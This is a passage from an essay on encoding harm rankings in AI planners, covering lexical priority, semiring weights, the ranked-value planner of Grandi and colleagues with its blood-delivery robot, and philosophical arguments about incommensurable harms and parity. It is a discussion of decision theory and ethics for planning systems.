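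Many people think harm should not be scored with a single number. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, consider a choice between saving a life and preventing any number of mild headaches, and report that many moral theorists would always save the life. These theorists accept lexical priority, the view that any amount of the higher harm is worse than every amount of the lower one. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first letters are the same.

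The philosopher James Griffin gave a reason for rankings of this kind. He held that fifty years of very good life outrank any number of years at a level just worth living. A very good life contains close personal relations, some understanding of what makes life worthwhile and the chance to accomplish something. A life just worth living contains none of these, and in his view extra years at that level don't supply them. The parallel claim about harms is that death or the loss of one's mind takes away things that no number of bruises takes away.

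Designers also have a practical reason to like lexical priority. A planner that puts deaths first can't sacrifice a life for convenience, whereas an additive planner with a badly chosen weight may do so before anyone notices the error.

Lexical priority violates only one expected-utility axiom, continuity, as Stefánsson notes in a paper criticizing the approach. The main objections concern small risks of a grave harm and series of harms in which each is only slightly worse than the next. Huemer (2010) pressed the objection about risk in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, and *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* answers it.

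### Trumping and discontinuity

Griffin distinguished two strengths of priority. One value "trumps" another if any amount of the first outranks any amount of the second. Under the weaker relation, "discontinuity", enough of the first outranks any amount of the second, but a small amount may not. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call these relations strong and weak superiority, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* restates them for harms. If fractures trump bruises, one fracture is worse than any number of bruises. If there is only a discontinuity, five bruises might be worse than one fracture, even though three fractures are worse than any number of bruises.

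Discontinuity sounds more reasonable, since it doesn't imply that a hairline crack in one toe is worse than bruising a whole city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is also consistent with giving every harm an exact numerical value. If the first bruise in a plan counts 1 and each further bruise counts 90% as much as the one before, the total for bruises stays below 10 however many there are. If every fracture counts 4, five bruises (about 4.1) are worse than one fracture and sixteen (about 8.1) are worse than two, but three fractures count 12, which no number of bruises can reach.

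However, a planner can't get this result by adding fixed weights. If five bruises are at least as bad as one fracture, then by addition fifteen are at least as bad as three. Karsten Klint Jensen showed in 2008 that discontinuity turns into trumping under a condition weaker than additivity, and Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, weakened the condition further. Besides a complete and transitive ranking, Cato assumes only that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. For harms, this means that replacing each of the three fractures in turn with five bruises never makes the plan better. Fifteen bruises are therefore at least as bad as three fractures, which contradicts the discontinuity. The example with shrinking bruises avoids this contradiction because it violates Cato's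 condition. Five more bruises add less than 4 to a plan that already contains several.

This matters for Majer and Sedlár's method because the distributive law implies Cato's condition. Let b be at least as good as a, so that a ⊕ b = b. Then

(c ⊗ a) ⊕ (c ⊗ b) = c ⊗ (a ⊕ b) = c ⊗ b,

so c ⊗ b is at least as good as c ⊗ a. It follows that if a semiring ranks every pair of scores, one harm in it either trumps another or has no priority over it at all. A designer who wants discontinuity without trumping has to keep a count of the bruises in the program's state and convert the count into a score at the end, through the function f. That greatly increases the number of states the calculation has to handle.

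### Priority among outcomes and prohibitions on actions

Huemer's term "lexical priority" covers both theories that rank outcomes and theories that absolutely prohibit certain actions. The two can conflict. Suppose that five people will die unless the planner kills a sixth. If outcomes are ranked by deaths first, one death is better than five, so the planner should kill the sixth person. An absolute prohibition on killing rules this out, even though more people die as a result. Deontologists, who hold that good results don't justify treating people in certain ways, disagree about whether any prohibition is this strict.

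The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that someone can give extreme suffering lexical priority when ranking outcomes and still believe that people sometimes have a duty to do something other than minimize it.

The damage statements in Majer and Sedlár's test describe states of affairs, so they naturally express a ranking of outcomes. "Someone has died" is true whoever caused the death. To express a prohibition, a designer would need a statement about the planner's own conduct, such as "the planner's last action killed someone". The planner may then make the right choices for the wrong reason, since it would avoid killing because of a bad score, while a deontologist would avoid it because it would wrong the victim. *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* raises the general worry that even a decision model that agrees with a non-consequentialist about what to do may misrepresent the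 motivation.

### A planner with ranked values

Majer and Sedlár present their method as a complement to an existing planner that uses ranks instead of weights. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues designed that planner with robots in mind and describe it in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022). They write each value as a formula of linear temporal logic, which supplements "not" and "and" with operators that describe how a situation develops over time.

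| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X φ | φ is true in the next state |
| φ U ψ | φ stays true until ψ is true |
| F φ | φ is true now or at some later time |
| G φ | φ is true now and at all later times |

"Never break a bone" becomes G ¬*fracture*. The language can also express rules about order, such as the paper's "if the weather is cold, close external doors immediately after opening them". Majer and Sedlár's test depends only on the current state, so it would need an extra statement to record whether someone has just opened a door.

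The designer also specifies when each action makes a statement true or false. Every action has exactly one outcome and the planner knows the starting state, so a plan produces a single history. That history either satisfies or violates each value.

Grandi and colleagues call it a moral conflict when no plan satisfies all the values, so the planner must give some up. Counting how many values each plan gives up can't distinguish a serious harm from a minor one. If the values are "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open", and the planner can satisfy only one, either choice gives up one value. Grandi and colleagues therefore sort the values into ranked sets Ω₁, Ω₂ and so on, and the planner consults a lower set only if the higher sets don't settle the choice.

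They define two ways of comparing plans within this structure. In the qualitative ordering, the planner goes down the ranks to the first one at which the two plans satisfy different values. One plan is better if it satisfies every value at that rank that the other does, and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a value there that the other violates, the plans are unranked, regardless of how they compare at lower ranks. In the quantitative ordering, the planner counts the values each plan satisfies at each rank, and the better plan is the one that satisfies more at the first rank where the counts differ.

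For example, suppose the top rank contains the values "no fracture", "no disclosure" and "no bruise". One plan satisfies only the first, and another satisfies only the other two. The qualitative ordering leaves these plans unranked, and the quantitative ordering ranks the second higher, although it breaks someone's bone. Counting treats all values of the same rank as equally important, so a designer who uses it has chosen a weight of 1 for each value.

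### The blood-delivery robot

The planner also has goals, called desires, and a number μ, the "degree of morality", determines their rank relative to the values. With two ranks of values, μ = 1 places the desires above both, μ = 2 between them, and μ = 3 below both.

In Grandi and colleagues' example, a robot carries blood through a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move and wait, or it can sound an air horn. Either action clears the path, and the robot can then move to its destination. Asking causes a delay. The horn annoys people, and near the operating theatre it is also dangerous. The formulas are

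- Ω₁ = {G ¬*dangerous*}
- Ω₂ = {G ¬*annoyed*}
- desires = {F *destination*, F (*destination* ∧ ¬*delayed*)}

The second desire is to arrive without having been delayed. Far from the theatre, asking and sounding the horn are both safe, and both get the robot to its destination. Asking also satisfies the value of not annoying anyone, while the horn satisfies the second desire. With μ = 3, the robot compares annoyance first, so it asks. With μ = 2, which Grandi and colleagues suggest for an urgent delivery to surgery, it compares desires first, so it sounds the horn. Near the theatre, the horn violates Ω₁, so the robot asks even when the delivery is urgent.

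| | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the theatre | horn | horn | ask |
| Near the theatre | horn | ask | ask |

With μ = 1, the robot would put speed before safety and sound the horn next to an operation. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to μ = 2 or μ = 3.

Ranking looks easy in the example partly because asking always works. If the person is deaf and only the horn will clear the path, then with μ = 3 standing still forever satisfies both values. It therefore ranks above delivering the blood, because no desire, however important, can make up for annoying one person. Majer and Sedlár's planner avoids this outcome by considering only plans that reach the goal. A surgical patient waiting for blood may also be in more danger from a delay than from the horn, but these formulas include delay only among the robot's desires, and Ω₁ gives priority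 only to preventing the dangers someone has included in it.

Comparing two given plans is computationally easy. The planner generates the history of each plan, checks every formula against it and goes down the ranks, all in an amount of time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The result is also easy to explain to a person, since some value or set of values always decides between the two plans. Finding a plan is much harder. Grandi and colleagues prove that three problems are PSPACE-complete:

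- deciding whether the values conflict
- deciding whether a given set of values is a largest set that one plan can satisfy
- deciding whether some other plan, up to a given length, is better than a given one

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving them. Ordinary planning is already PSPACE-complete, so ranking the values doesn't put the problem in a harder class. In practice, though, a planner may be unable to guarantee that it has found an undominated plan, and Grandi and colleagues suggest looking for approximate methods or simpler versions of the language. They had not yet tested the model on a robot.

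They acknowledge that the system is less able to express values that a plan can satisfy by degree. One bruise violates G ¬*bruise* as much as six hundred do. A designer could add values such as "never a second bruise" and "never a third", but would need a new formula for every number that matters. Majer and Sedlár's method avoids this problem by accumulating weights, which is a reason to try to express the ranks as weights.

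### Three ways to turn a priority into weights

The simplest method is to give the higher harm a weight of ∞. Plans with one fracture and plans with ten then tie at ∞, as with killings in the tropical semiring. Lesser harms also no longer affect the score of a plan that includes a fracture, so a plan with one fracture ties with a plan that has one fracture and forty bruises.

The backward calculation reduces this problem slightly. Choices after the last fracture still have finite values when the planner reaches them, so recording the better branch preserves some guidance, but all choices before it tie. If the damage statement stays true, as "someone has died" does, the test adds ∞ after every later step and the calculation gives no guidance.

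Arrhenius and Rabinowicz identify the same problem in moral philosophy. If a strongly superior good has infinite value, it is hard to see how two could be better than one. If its value is instead finite but of a higher order, each additional one makes the outcome better. Infinite badness is therefore a poor way to express lexical priority among outcomes, but it fits an absolute prohibition on the planner's own actions much better. If every plan that reaches the goal involves a forbidden act, the right response may be to abandon the goal, and then it doesn't matter that the forbidden plans tie.

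A designer can avoid the tie by using a large finite weight, if the number of lesser harms is limited. If a plan can cause at most 100 bruises, each with a weight of 1, a fracture needs a weight of more than 100. With a weight of 101, one fracture is worse than 100 bruises, and two fractures (202) are worse than one fracture and 100 bruises (201). The weights grow quickly as tiers are added, because each must exceed the largest possible total of all the tiers below it. With five tiers and at most 100 harms in each, the weights are 1, 101, 10,201, 1,030,301 and 104,060,401.

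The limit may be wrong. If someone later uses the planner in a building with 250 people, it will break a bone to avoid 102 bruises, and nothing in the program will show that the priority has failed. A loop makes the limit harder to find, since it can repeat a harm indefinitely. If there are finitely many states and every action has one outcome, a best plan never needs to visit a state twice, so the number of states gives a limit, though often a very large one.

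The third method replaces the single weight with a list of weights, one for each tier. Sproat, Yarmohammadi and colleagues (2014), in *Applications of Lexicographic Semirings to Problems in Speech and Language Processing*, describe the algebra. For two tiers, the operations are

(a₁, a₂) ⊗ (b₁, b₂) = (a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂)

(a₁, a₂) ⊕ (b₁, b₂) = (a₁, a₂) if a₁ < b₁, or if a₁ = b₁ and a₂ < b₂; otherwise (b₁, b₂)

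The operation ⊗ adds each tier separately, and ⊕ compares the first tier and uses the second to break ties. "No weight" is (0, 0) and the absolute weight is (∞, ∞). This semiring always returns the score of an actual plan, unlike the one that takes the minimum of each total separately. For example, (1, 4) ⊕ (3, 2) is (1, 4).

Sproat and colleagues illustrate longer lists with a theory of pronunciation in which rules are strictly ranked, so breaking a higher rule once is worse than breaking a lower one any number of times. Speakers use the form that breaks the least important rules. The theory explains why the plural of "dish" sounds like "dishiz". The form "dishz" breaks the top rule, which forbids two hissing sounds in a row, and scores (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Plain "dish" drops a sound and scores (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). "Dishiz" only adds a sound, which breaks the fourth rule and scores (0, 0, 0, 1,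 0), so speakers use it. A planner that ranks harms in the same way follows lexical priority.

The following table compares the three methods for fractures and bruises. The finite weight of 101 is based on there being at most 100 bruises, but the second plan has more.

| Fractures | Bruises | Fracture = ∞ | Fracture = 101 | List of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | (0, 100) |
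| 0 | 250 | 250 | 250 | (0, 250) |
| 1 | 0 | ∞ | 101 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 40 | ∞ | 141 | (1, 40) |
| 3 | 0 | ∞ | 303 | (3, 0) |

Only the list of weights ranks all five plans in the intended order, which is the order of the rows. It needs no limit on bruises, and it still distinguishes between plans when a fracture is unavoidable. The backward calculation still works because the semiring laws hold.

These laws hold only if ∞ never appears in a list next to a finite number. Suppose a designer allows (∞, 0) as a weight and the planner adds it to two options, (1, 5) and (2, 0). Comparing the options first and then adding the weight gives (∞, 5). Adding first gives (∞, 5) and (∞, 0), and comparing those gives (∞, 0). The results differ, which violates the distributive law, so a designer who wants an absolute prohibition on top of the tiers has to use (∞, ∞).

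Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that real numbers can represent any complete and transitive ranking with countably many levels, including one with lexical priority. If any fracture is worse than any number of bruises, for example, a plan with x fractures and y bruises can be given the score x + y/(y + 1). Six bruises then score 6/7, six hundred score 600/601, and one fracture scores 1. But a plan's score isn't always the sum of the scores of its separate harms. One bruise scores ½, so adding the scores of two bruises gives 1, the same as a fracture, although the formula gives two bruises ⅔. Lexical priority is therefore compatible with a single number for each whole plan, but if the number of lesser harms has no limit, it isn't compatible with giving each harm a finite weight and adding the weights.

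### What would justify the order of the tiers

The algebra works for any order of tiers, and the order can determine which plan is chosen. If fractures come first, disclosures second and bruises third, the plans in the three-plan example score (1, 0, 0) for P1, (0, 0, 6) for P2 and (0, 3, 0) for P3. P2 wins, and would still win if it caused six hundred bruises instead of six. If bruises come second and disclosures third, P3 wins.

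Putting disclosures above bruises requires a much stronger judgment than a weight of 3 does, because it makes one disclosure, even of a trivial record, worse than any number of bruises. Few people would accept this on reflection. Tiers based on severity are more plausible than tiers based on kind. A designer might put the disclosure of someone's HIV status to a violent relative in a high tier and the disclosure of a shoe size in the lowest. The designer then has to decide where one tier ends and the next begins, and a small difference in severity across a boundary will outweigh any difference in the number of harms.

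John Stuart Mill proposed a test for such rankings. One pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying. To apply the test to harms, researchers can ask people who have had both fractures and bruises whether they would accept any number of bruises to avoid a fracture. Their answers are better evidence than a designer's intuition. But a person can suffer only so many bruises in a lifetime, so the answers support putting a fracture before a limited number of bruises, which a large finite weight can express just as well.

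The test also concerns trade-offs within one life. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz stress that a priority can hold when aggregating the parts of a person's life but fail when aggregating the lives in a population, or the other way round. Even if a patient would accept any number of bruises to avoid a fracture, it does not follow that a planner may bruise any number of other people to spare her a fracture.

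Each step in the order needs its own argument. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that giving extreme suffering priority over mild suffering doesn't imply giving it priority over premature death or violations of rights. Similarly, a strong case for putting deaths above headaches doesn't justify putting fractures above disclosures. Without an argument for ranking one harm above another, the designer can put both in the same tier, as Sproat and colleagues do with rules of equal rank, and weigh them against each other. A planner with deaths in the first tier and all other harms in the second would still need weights that set how many bruises are as bad as a fracture.

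## The case that some harms have no common measure

Some philosophers deny that harms can always be weighted on a single scale. They think a lasting injury and a grave breach of trust, for example, can differ so much in kind that no number expresses how much worse one is than the other. If they are right, a designer who gives these harms weights of 10 and 3 is making the numbers up, because there is no true ratio to estimate.

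Harms with no common measure are usually called "incommensurable", a term that goes back to a discovery in geometry. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers equals the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that the side and the diagonal still share a scale, because the real numbers include both 1 and √2. A defender of damage scores might hope that someone will find a shared scale for harms too. The main argument for unranked harms is meant to rule out every numerical scale.

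### Three claims about harms

Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for several different claims. Three of them matter for a damage score, and each causes a different problem.

| Claim | Applied to an injury and a breach of trust | Effect on a damage score |
|---|---|---|
| The harms are ranked, but no unit measures both | The injury is worse, but there is no fact about how much worse | The planner can order single harms but can't add them |
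| The harms are unranked | Neither is worse, and they are not equally bad | The planner can't order them, so there is no minimum to take |
| The harms are incomparable | No positive relation holds between them, not even being on a par | There may also be no justified choice between them |

If two harms are incomparable, they are unranked, and if they are unranked, they have no common unit. The reverse doesn't hold in either case. Chang's *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* gives the example of justice and mercy, which plausibly have no common unit. Yet a state policy of proportional punishment contributes more to the state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write a ticket. Things can therefore be ranked without a common unit, but their ranks, like the panel's severity grades, can't be meaningfully added.

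The lack of a common unit may also affect only some comparisons between harms. Chang distinguishes the weak claim that no single unit measures all values from the strong claim that no two values share a unit. If only the weak claim is true, a designer can't add all harms into one total, but may still be able to add fractures to bruises and count disclosures separately. Aristotle denied that money measures all value, but hinted that an agreed currency might work well enough for practical purposes. Some designers may want to claim only that their weights work well enough in practice.

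### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a planner has two ways to reach its goal. One causes a stranger several months of pain and a permanently stiff wrist. The other gives a patient's employer her psychiatric records, which the hospital had promised to keep private. The argument that the two harms are unranked has three premises.

1. The injury is not worse than the breach, and the breach is not worse than the injury.
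2. A slightly milder injury, with one day less of pain, is better than the injury.
3. The slightly milder injury is not better than the breach.

If the injury and the breach were equally bad, anything better than the injury would also be better than the breach. The milder injury is better than the injury but not better than the breach, so the injury and the breach are not equally bad. By the first premise, neither is worse than the other, so they are unranked.

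No damage score can reproduce these three judgments. Let i, m and b be the scores of the injury, the milder injury and the breach. The first judgment is that neither the injury nor the breach is worse than the other, so i = b. The second is that the milder injury is less bad than the injury, so m < i, and therefore m < b. But the third is that the milder injury is not less bad than the breach, so m cannot be less than b. Changing the weights doesn't help, because no three numbers can meet all three conditions.

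Chang (2002) named the argument in *The Possibility of Parity* and credited Ronald de Sousa with introducing it in 1974. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between careers. People who believe in complete rankings have most reason to resist the third premise. To reject it in every case, they must say that whenever neither of two very different harms is worse, a difference of one day of pain is enough to make one of them worse.

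### Ignorance

Perhaps either the injury or the breach is worse, and people can't tell which because the harms are so different. If so, a correct weight exists and better evidence might reveal it. Chang calls this reading epistemicist.

Chang's first answer is a case in which someone tastes a sharp, pungent coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Ignorance seems unlikely here, because she knows everything relevant and has authority over what tastes better to her. But the case establishes only that tastes can be unranked, and a designer who compares harms to other people lacks that kind of authority.

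Her other example is closer to the designer's position. A philosophy department reads all the published work of two candidates, collects opinions from around the world and concludes that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is better. Anyone who thinks such committees are always wrong has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly. This counts somewhat against the epistemicist's view, though a careful committee can be confident and wrong.

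Chang also has a version that doesn't rely on judging any particular pair. In this version, only the length of the pain changes, and the rest of the injury stays the same. The injury is better than the breach if the pain is short enough, and worse if it is long enough. Chang's premise, applied to this case, is that a single day can't take the injury from better than the breach to worse than it. Some length of pain must then make the injury neither better nor worse. If the two harms were equally bad at that length, half a day less would make the injury better than the breach, and half a day more would make it worse. Those two injuries differ by one day, which contradicts the premise, so the harms must be unranked at that length.

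### Vagueness

The premise about single days resembles the premise in the paradox of the heap that removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The heap premise seems true only because "heap" is vague. If "worse" is vague too, it may be neither true nor false that some injuries are worse than the breach. Those injuries would be borderline cases, like a man with thinning hair who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl's argument from grammar leads to the same reading.

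John Broome has tried to show that if "worse" is vague, no options are truly unranked. His argument compares a series of injuries, from trivial to catastrophic, with the same breach. The breach is clearly worse than the mild injuries, the severe injuries are clearly worse than the breach, and the cases in between are unclear. Suppose that some of the injuries in between are truly unranked against the breach. Since "worse" is vague, the boundary between this group and the more severe injuries should be vague too. Just above the group, there should be an injury for which it is false that the breach is worse, but neither true nor false that the injury is worse.

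Broome's collapsing principle rules this out. Under that principle, x is worse than y if it is false that y is worse than x and not false that x is worse than y. The injury at the edge would then be worse than the breach, and the edge would be sharp. Broome finds sharp edges unbelievable, so he concludes that the whole middle region consists of borderline cases and that nothing in it is unranked.

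The principle is the argument's weak point. Broome defends it by comparing it to a pair of scales, which tip towards the heavier object however slight the difference. Chang objects that the comparison is convincing only for qualities with a cardinal measure, such as weight, and whether harms have one is the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several published counterexamples and attempts to defend the principle or a modified version of it.

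The collapsing principle has a simple counterexample. Suppose two breaches are alike except that one also embarrassed the patient's cousin, and it is indeterminate whether a cousin's embarrassment counts towards the badness of a breach. It is false that the breach without the embarrassment is worse. It is not false that the breach with the embarrassment is worse, because the embarrassment might count. The collapsing principle then implies that it is true that the breach with the embarrassment is worse. But it isn't true, because the embarrassment might not count, in which case the breaches are equally bad.

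Even if Broome's argument fails, the unclear cases might be borderline cases. Chang proposes a test based on how people may settle such cases. If someone has to sort a borderline man into a "bald" pile or a "not bald" pile, tossing a coin is acceptable, and two people who sort him differently don't really disagree. But tossing a coin to decide whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy would be absurd, and two people who gave different answers would really disagree. Chang concludes that hard moral comparisons are not borderline cases, at least as philosophers have understood vagueness so far. She admits that there might be another kind of vagueness whose borderline cases always remain open to argument. The vagueness reading is also simpler, because everyone already accepts that evaluative words are vague.

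The dispute determines what kind of decision designers make when they set a weight. Suppose one designer weights a breach at 8 and another at 12. If the comparison is vague and both numbers are admissible, they can toss a coin. If Chang is right, they have a moral disagreement, and a coin toss would hide it. There is a correct weight for them to find only if the problem is ignorance.

### Parity and the chaining argument

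Most people who accept the small-improvement argument conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks this overlooks a fourth relation, "on a par", that can hold when "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not. Her argument starts with the claim that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative either.

For harms, the argument starts with the unranked injury and breach. Suppose the wrist becomes less stiff in small steps until the injury is trivial. The breach is clearly worse than this trivial injury, so the two are comparable. Reversing the steps makes the injury slightly worse each time. Chang's principle is that a small change in a single respect can't make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. Every injury in the sequence is therefore comparable with the breach, including the original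 one. Since the original injury is neither better than the breach, worse, nor equally bad, some fourth relation must hold between them.

This chain has the form of a heap argument even more clearly than the small-improvement argument does. Chang replies that "comparable" seems to be all-or-nothing, though she doesn't regard this as decisive. She adds that if the three familiar relations definitely don't hold, "comparable" could be indeterminate only if there were a fourth relation, and her opponents would then have to concede that parity is possible. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chain still relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with", and that Chang's defence addresses only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine it. The chaining argument is therefore less secure than the argument it builds on, and one can accept that two harms are unranked without accepting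 that they are on a par.

Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested a clearer definition of parity. Two options are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either, whereas one is better if everyone is rationally required to prefer it. One patient could then prefer the injury and another the breach without either being mistaken.

### Goods that depend on not having a price

Raz and Elizabeth Anderson reject a common measure for a different reason, which is the nature of certain goods. Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks this is because refusing to trade companionship for money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. He thinks a person who takes the money has only chosen a kind of life that excludes companionship and hasn't acted against reason. He therefore doesn't conclude that companionship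 is worth more than money, since accepting the offer would then be against reason.

Medical confidentiality might work in the same way. If a disclosure has a weight of 3 and a bruise has a weight of 1, a hospital's planner will disclose a patient's record to prevent four bruises. A patient who learns this may stop confiding in her doctor, even if the planner never discloses anything. Publishing the weight would then cause some of the harm the weight is supposed to measure.

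Anderson argues that a comparison with no practical function has no truth value. In her view, a comparison can lack such a function in three ways. It may be pointless, as a complete ranking of works of art would be. It may leave no room for whims, as when someone decides how to spend a free Sunday. Or the goods may play such different roles that comparing their overall value makes no sense. If a woman could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, then in ordinary moral thinking she would ask what she owes to each person, not compare their worth.

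According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang replies that people sometimes do need to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, that whims have a legitimate role in only a small range of choices, and that two goods can be comparable without having a value in common. The first point seems particularly strong for planning, because a planner that has to choose between a disclosure and a fracture has a practical use for the comparison, even if ranking paintings is pointless.

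Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers her a million dollars to end a close friendship. She argues that philosophers who see incommensurability in such cases have mistaken emphatic comparability for it. If friendship is emphatically better than money, a designer should rank it in a higher tier. Raz's example would then support lexical priority, not unranked harms. Raz could still reply that people who accept the offer aren't making a mistake, which is hard to explain if friendship is so much better than money.

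The feeling that nothing can make up for a loss is also weak evidence that harms cannot be ranked. James Griffin points out that a loss can be irreplaceable even when the choice was easy. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate still misses out on the chocolate.

### Keeping a list instead of a minimum

Suppose a designer decides that fractures, bruises and disclosures have no common measure and keeps a separate total for each, in that order. P1 then scores (1, 0, 0), P2 scores (0, 6, 0) and P3 scores (0, 0, 3). If ⊕ takes the smallest total of each kind, the best score is (0, 0, 0), which would mean that some plan does no harm, although all three do.

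The remedy is to let the value of a program be a set of scores. One score dominates another if it is at least as low for every kind of harm and lower for at least one. The operations on sets A and B are

A ⊕ B = the undominated members of A ∪ B

A ⊗ B = the undominated members of {a + b : a in A, b in B}

Here ⊕ combines the two sets and removes every dominated score, while ⊗ adds each score in one set to each score in the other and then removes the dominated sums. "No weight" is {(0, 0, 0)}, and the absolute weight is the empty set, so a forbidden plan disappears from the list. The operation ⊕ is idempotent because uniting a set with itself changes nothing. The distributive law holds because a dominated score stays dominated when the same amount is added to it and to the score that dominates it, so removing it early never affects the final list. Majer and Sedlár's construction and the backward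 calculation therefore still work.

Loops cause no special difficulty, because any set of whole-number lists of the same length has only finitely many undominated members, even if the set is infinite (Dickson's lemma).

This algebra also avoids the loss in the hospital with two planning programs. Leave out disclosures and write each score as (fractures, bruises). One program can cause a fracture or nine bruises, and the other can cause a fracture or four bruises. Combining them gives

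{(1, 0), (0, 9)} ⊗ {(1, 0), (0, 4)} = {(2, 0), (1, 4), (0, 13)}.

The two programs produced the fourth sum, (1, 9), when they used different weights. The operation removes it because (1, 4) has the same number of fractures and five fewer bruises. A single calculation that covers both choices therefore avoids this loss even without shared weights.

Without a common measure, the list of plans that no other plan dominates can be long. If a planner chooses ten times between one fracture and one bruise, there are 1,024 plans but only 11 different scores, each made up of a count of fractures and a count of bruises. If the number of injuries at stake doubles with each choice, from one to 512, all 1,024 plans have different scores and none dominates another, so the calculation saves no work over listing every plan.

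Dominance can also be too cautious. All three plans in the example stay on the list, and so would a plan with one bruise next to a plan with one fracture, although nobody doubts which is worse. The small-improvement argument supports only the claim that some pairs are unranked, but dominance leaves every trade-off between kinds of harm unranked, as if nobody could ever balance one kind against another. Chang makes an exception to her chaining principle for this sort of rule. Suppose that two people's levels of well-being are (10, 9) in one situation and (9, 10) in another, and that one situation is better only if somebody gains and nobody loses. The two situations are incomparable, but raising the 9 in the second by one gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). The chaining principle does not allow such a small change to make the difference.

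A designer can shorten the list of candidate plans by adding up the harms that share a unit. If fractures and bruises count as 10 and 1 on a scale of bodily injury, and disclosures stay separate, plans P1, P2 and P3 score (10, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 3). P2 now dominates P1, so the remaining choice is between P2's six bruises and P3's three disclosures.

### Why ranges don't replace the list

A simpler approach keeps one scale but gives each plan a range of numbers. The injury might score 8 to 12 and the breach 6 to 14. Joshua Gert proposed a rule of this kind for values in general. For damage, one plan is better than another under this rule only if its whole range lies below the other's.

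*Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (Chang, 2005) shows that this rule contradicts the small-improvement argument. A slightly milder breach would be better than the original only if its range were entirely below 6. Its range would then also be entirely below 8, so it would be better than the injury too. The rule also fails to make a plan equal to itself, because a range always overlaps itself.

Chang proves that, given some reasonable conditions, the only rule for ranges that allows parity is one that compares the two lower ends and the two upper ends. A plan is better if at least one end of its range is lower than the other plan's and neither end is higher. If one range lies strictly inside the other, as 8 to 12 lies inside 6 to 14, the plans are on a par.

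This rule has an implausible consequence. Among any three plans that are on a par, there are always two such that anything better than both is also better than the third. Chang's counterexample uses fruit juices, but one can also be given with harms. Suppose that one fracture, six bruises and three disclosures are on a par. One plan causes the bruises and the disclosures, a second causes the fracture and the disclosures, and a third causes the fracture and the bruises. Any two of these plans share one harm and otherwise differ only in harms that are on a par, so the plans are plausibly on a par too. A plan that causes only the disclosures is clearly better than the first and second plans, but it needn't be better than the third. Likewise, a plan that causes only the bruises needn't be better than the second, and a plan that causes only the fracture needn't be better than the first. Three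 separate totals can reproduce this pattern, but no assignment of ranges can, because a range has only two ends.

### Choosing from the list

A planner still has to choose when several plans remain. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a justified choice. An optimizing agent needs an option that is at least as good as every other. Sen's maximizing agent needs only an option that is not worse than any other. If one plan causes six bruises, the other causes three disclosures, and the two are unranked, the optimizer has no justified choice, while the maximizer may take either plan.

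Sen's weaker standard is convenient for a planner, and many decision theorists accept it. Chang thinks its appeal rests on a confusion. The law doesn't regulate toothbrushing, so brushing two or three times a day is legally justified by default. But practical reason covers everything people do intentionally, so it can't justify anything by default. On her view, if two options are incomparable, the reasons have run out and choosing either is an arbitrary leap, which she calls "plumping". Choosing between equally good options, which she calls "picking", is also arbitrary but is rationally permissible.

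Time or money can reasonably decide between the remaining plans if they are equally harmful. If their harms can't be ranked, a slightly cheaper plan may impose a very different harm on different people, and its lower cost is a poor reason to give the people it harms. It seems better to hand the list of plans to a person responsible for the outcome, at least when there is time.

### Permitted choices that end badly

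Sen's standard also permits a series of choices that leaves everyone worse off or no better off. Suppose a planner intends to cause six bruises, and then a plan with three disclosures becomes available. The two plans are unranked, so it switches. Later the original plan is no longer available, but a plan with seven bruises is. That plan and the three disclosures are also unranked, so it switches again. It ends up with one more bruise than it first planned, although it never chose a plan that was worse than the one it was giving up. A planner that recalculates its list whenever circumstances change could do this repeatedly.

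Broome answers that choosing three disclosures over six bruises also settles the choice between three disclosures and seven bruises. Someone may change their mind later, but they must then repudiate the earlier decision, because it makes no sense to endorse both at once. Chang reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing two kinds of permission. When options are equally good, one may choose either regardless of one's other choices, but when they are on a par, one may choose either only if this fits with those choices. Someone who has rejected six bruises for three disclosures therefore may not give up the disclosures for seven bruises. In later work, she adds that people can create a reason to stay with one of two options on a par by committing themselves to it.

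A programmer can implement the restriction by having the planner store the scores of rejected plans and exclude any later plan that one of them dominates. In the example, the stored score for the plan with six bruises excludes the plan with seven. The planner gains some of the consistency that fixed weights provide, but its choices now depend on its history. Two otherwise identical planners could choose differently from the same options, and a reviewer would need the stored scores to understand why.

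### Unranked harms and risk

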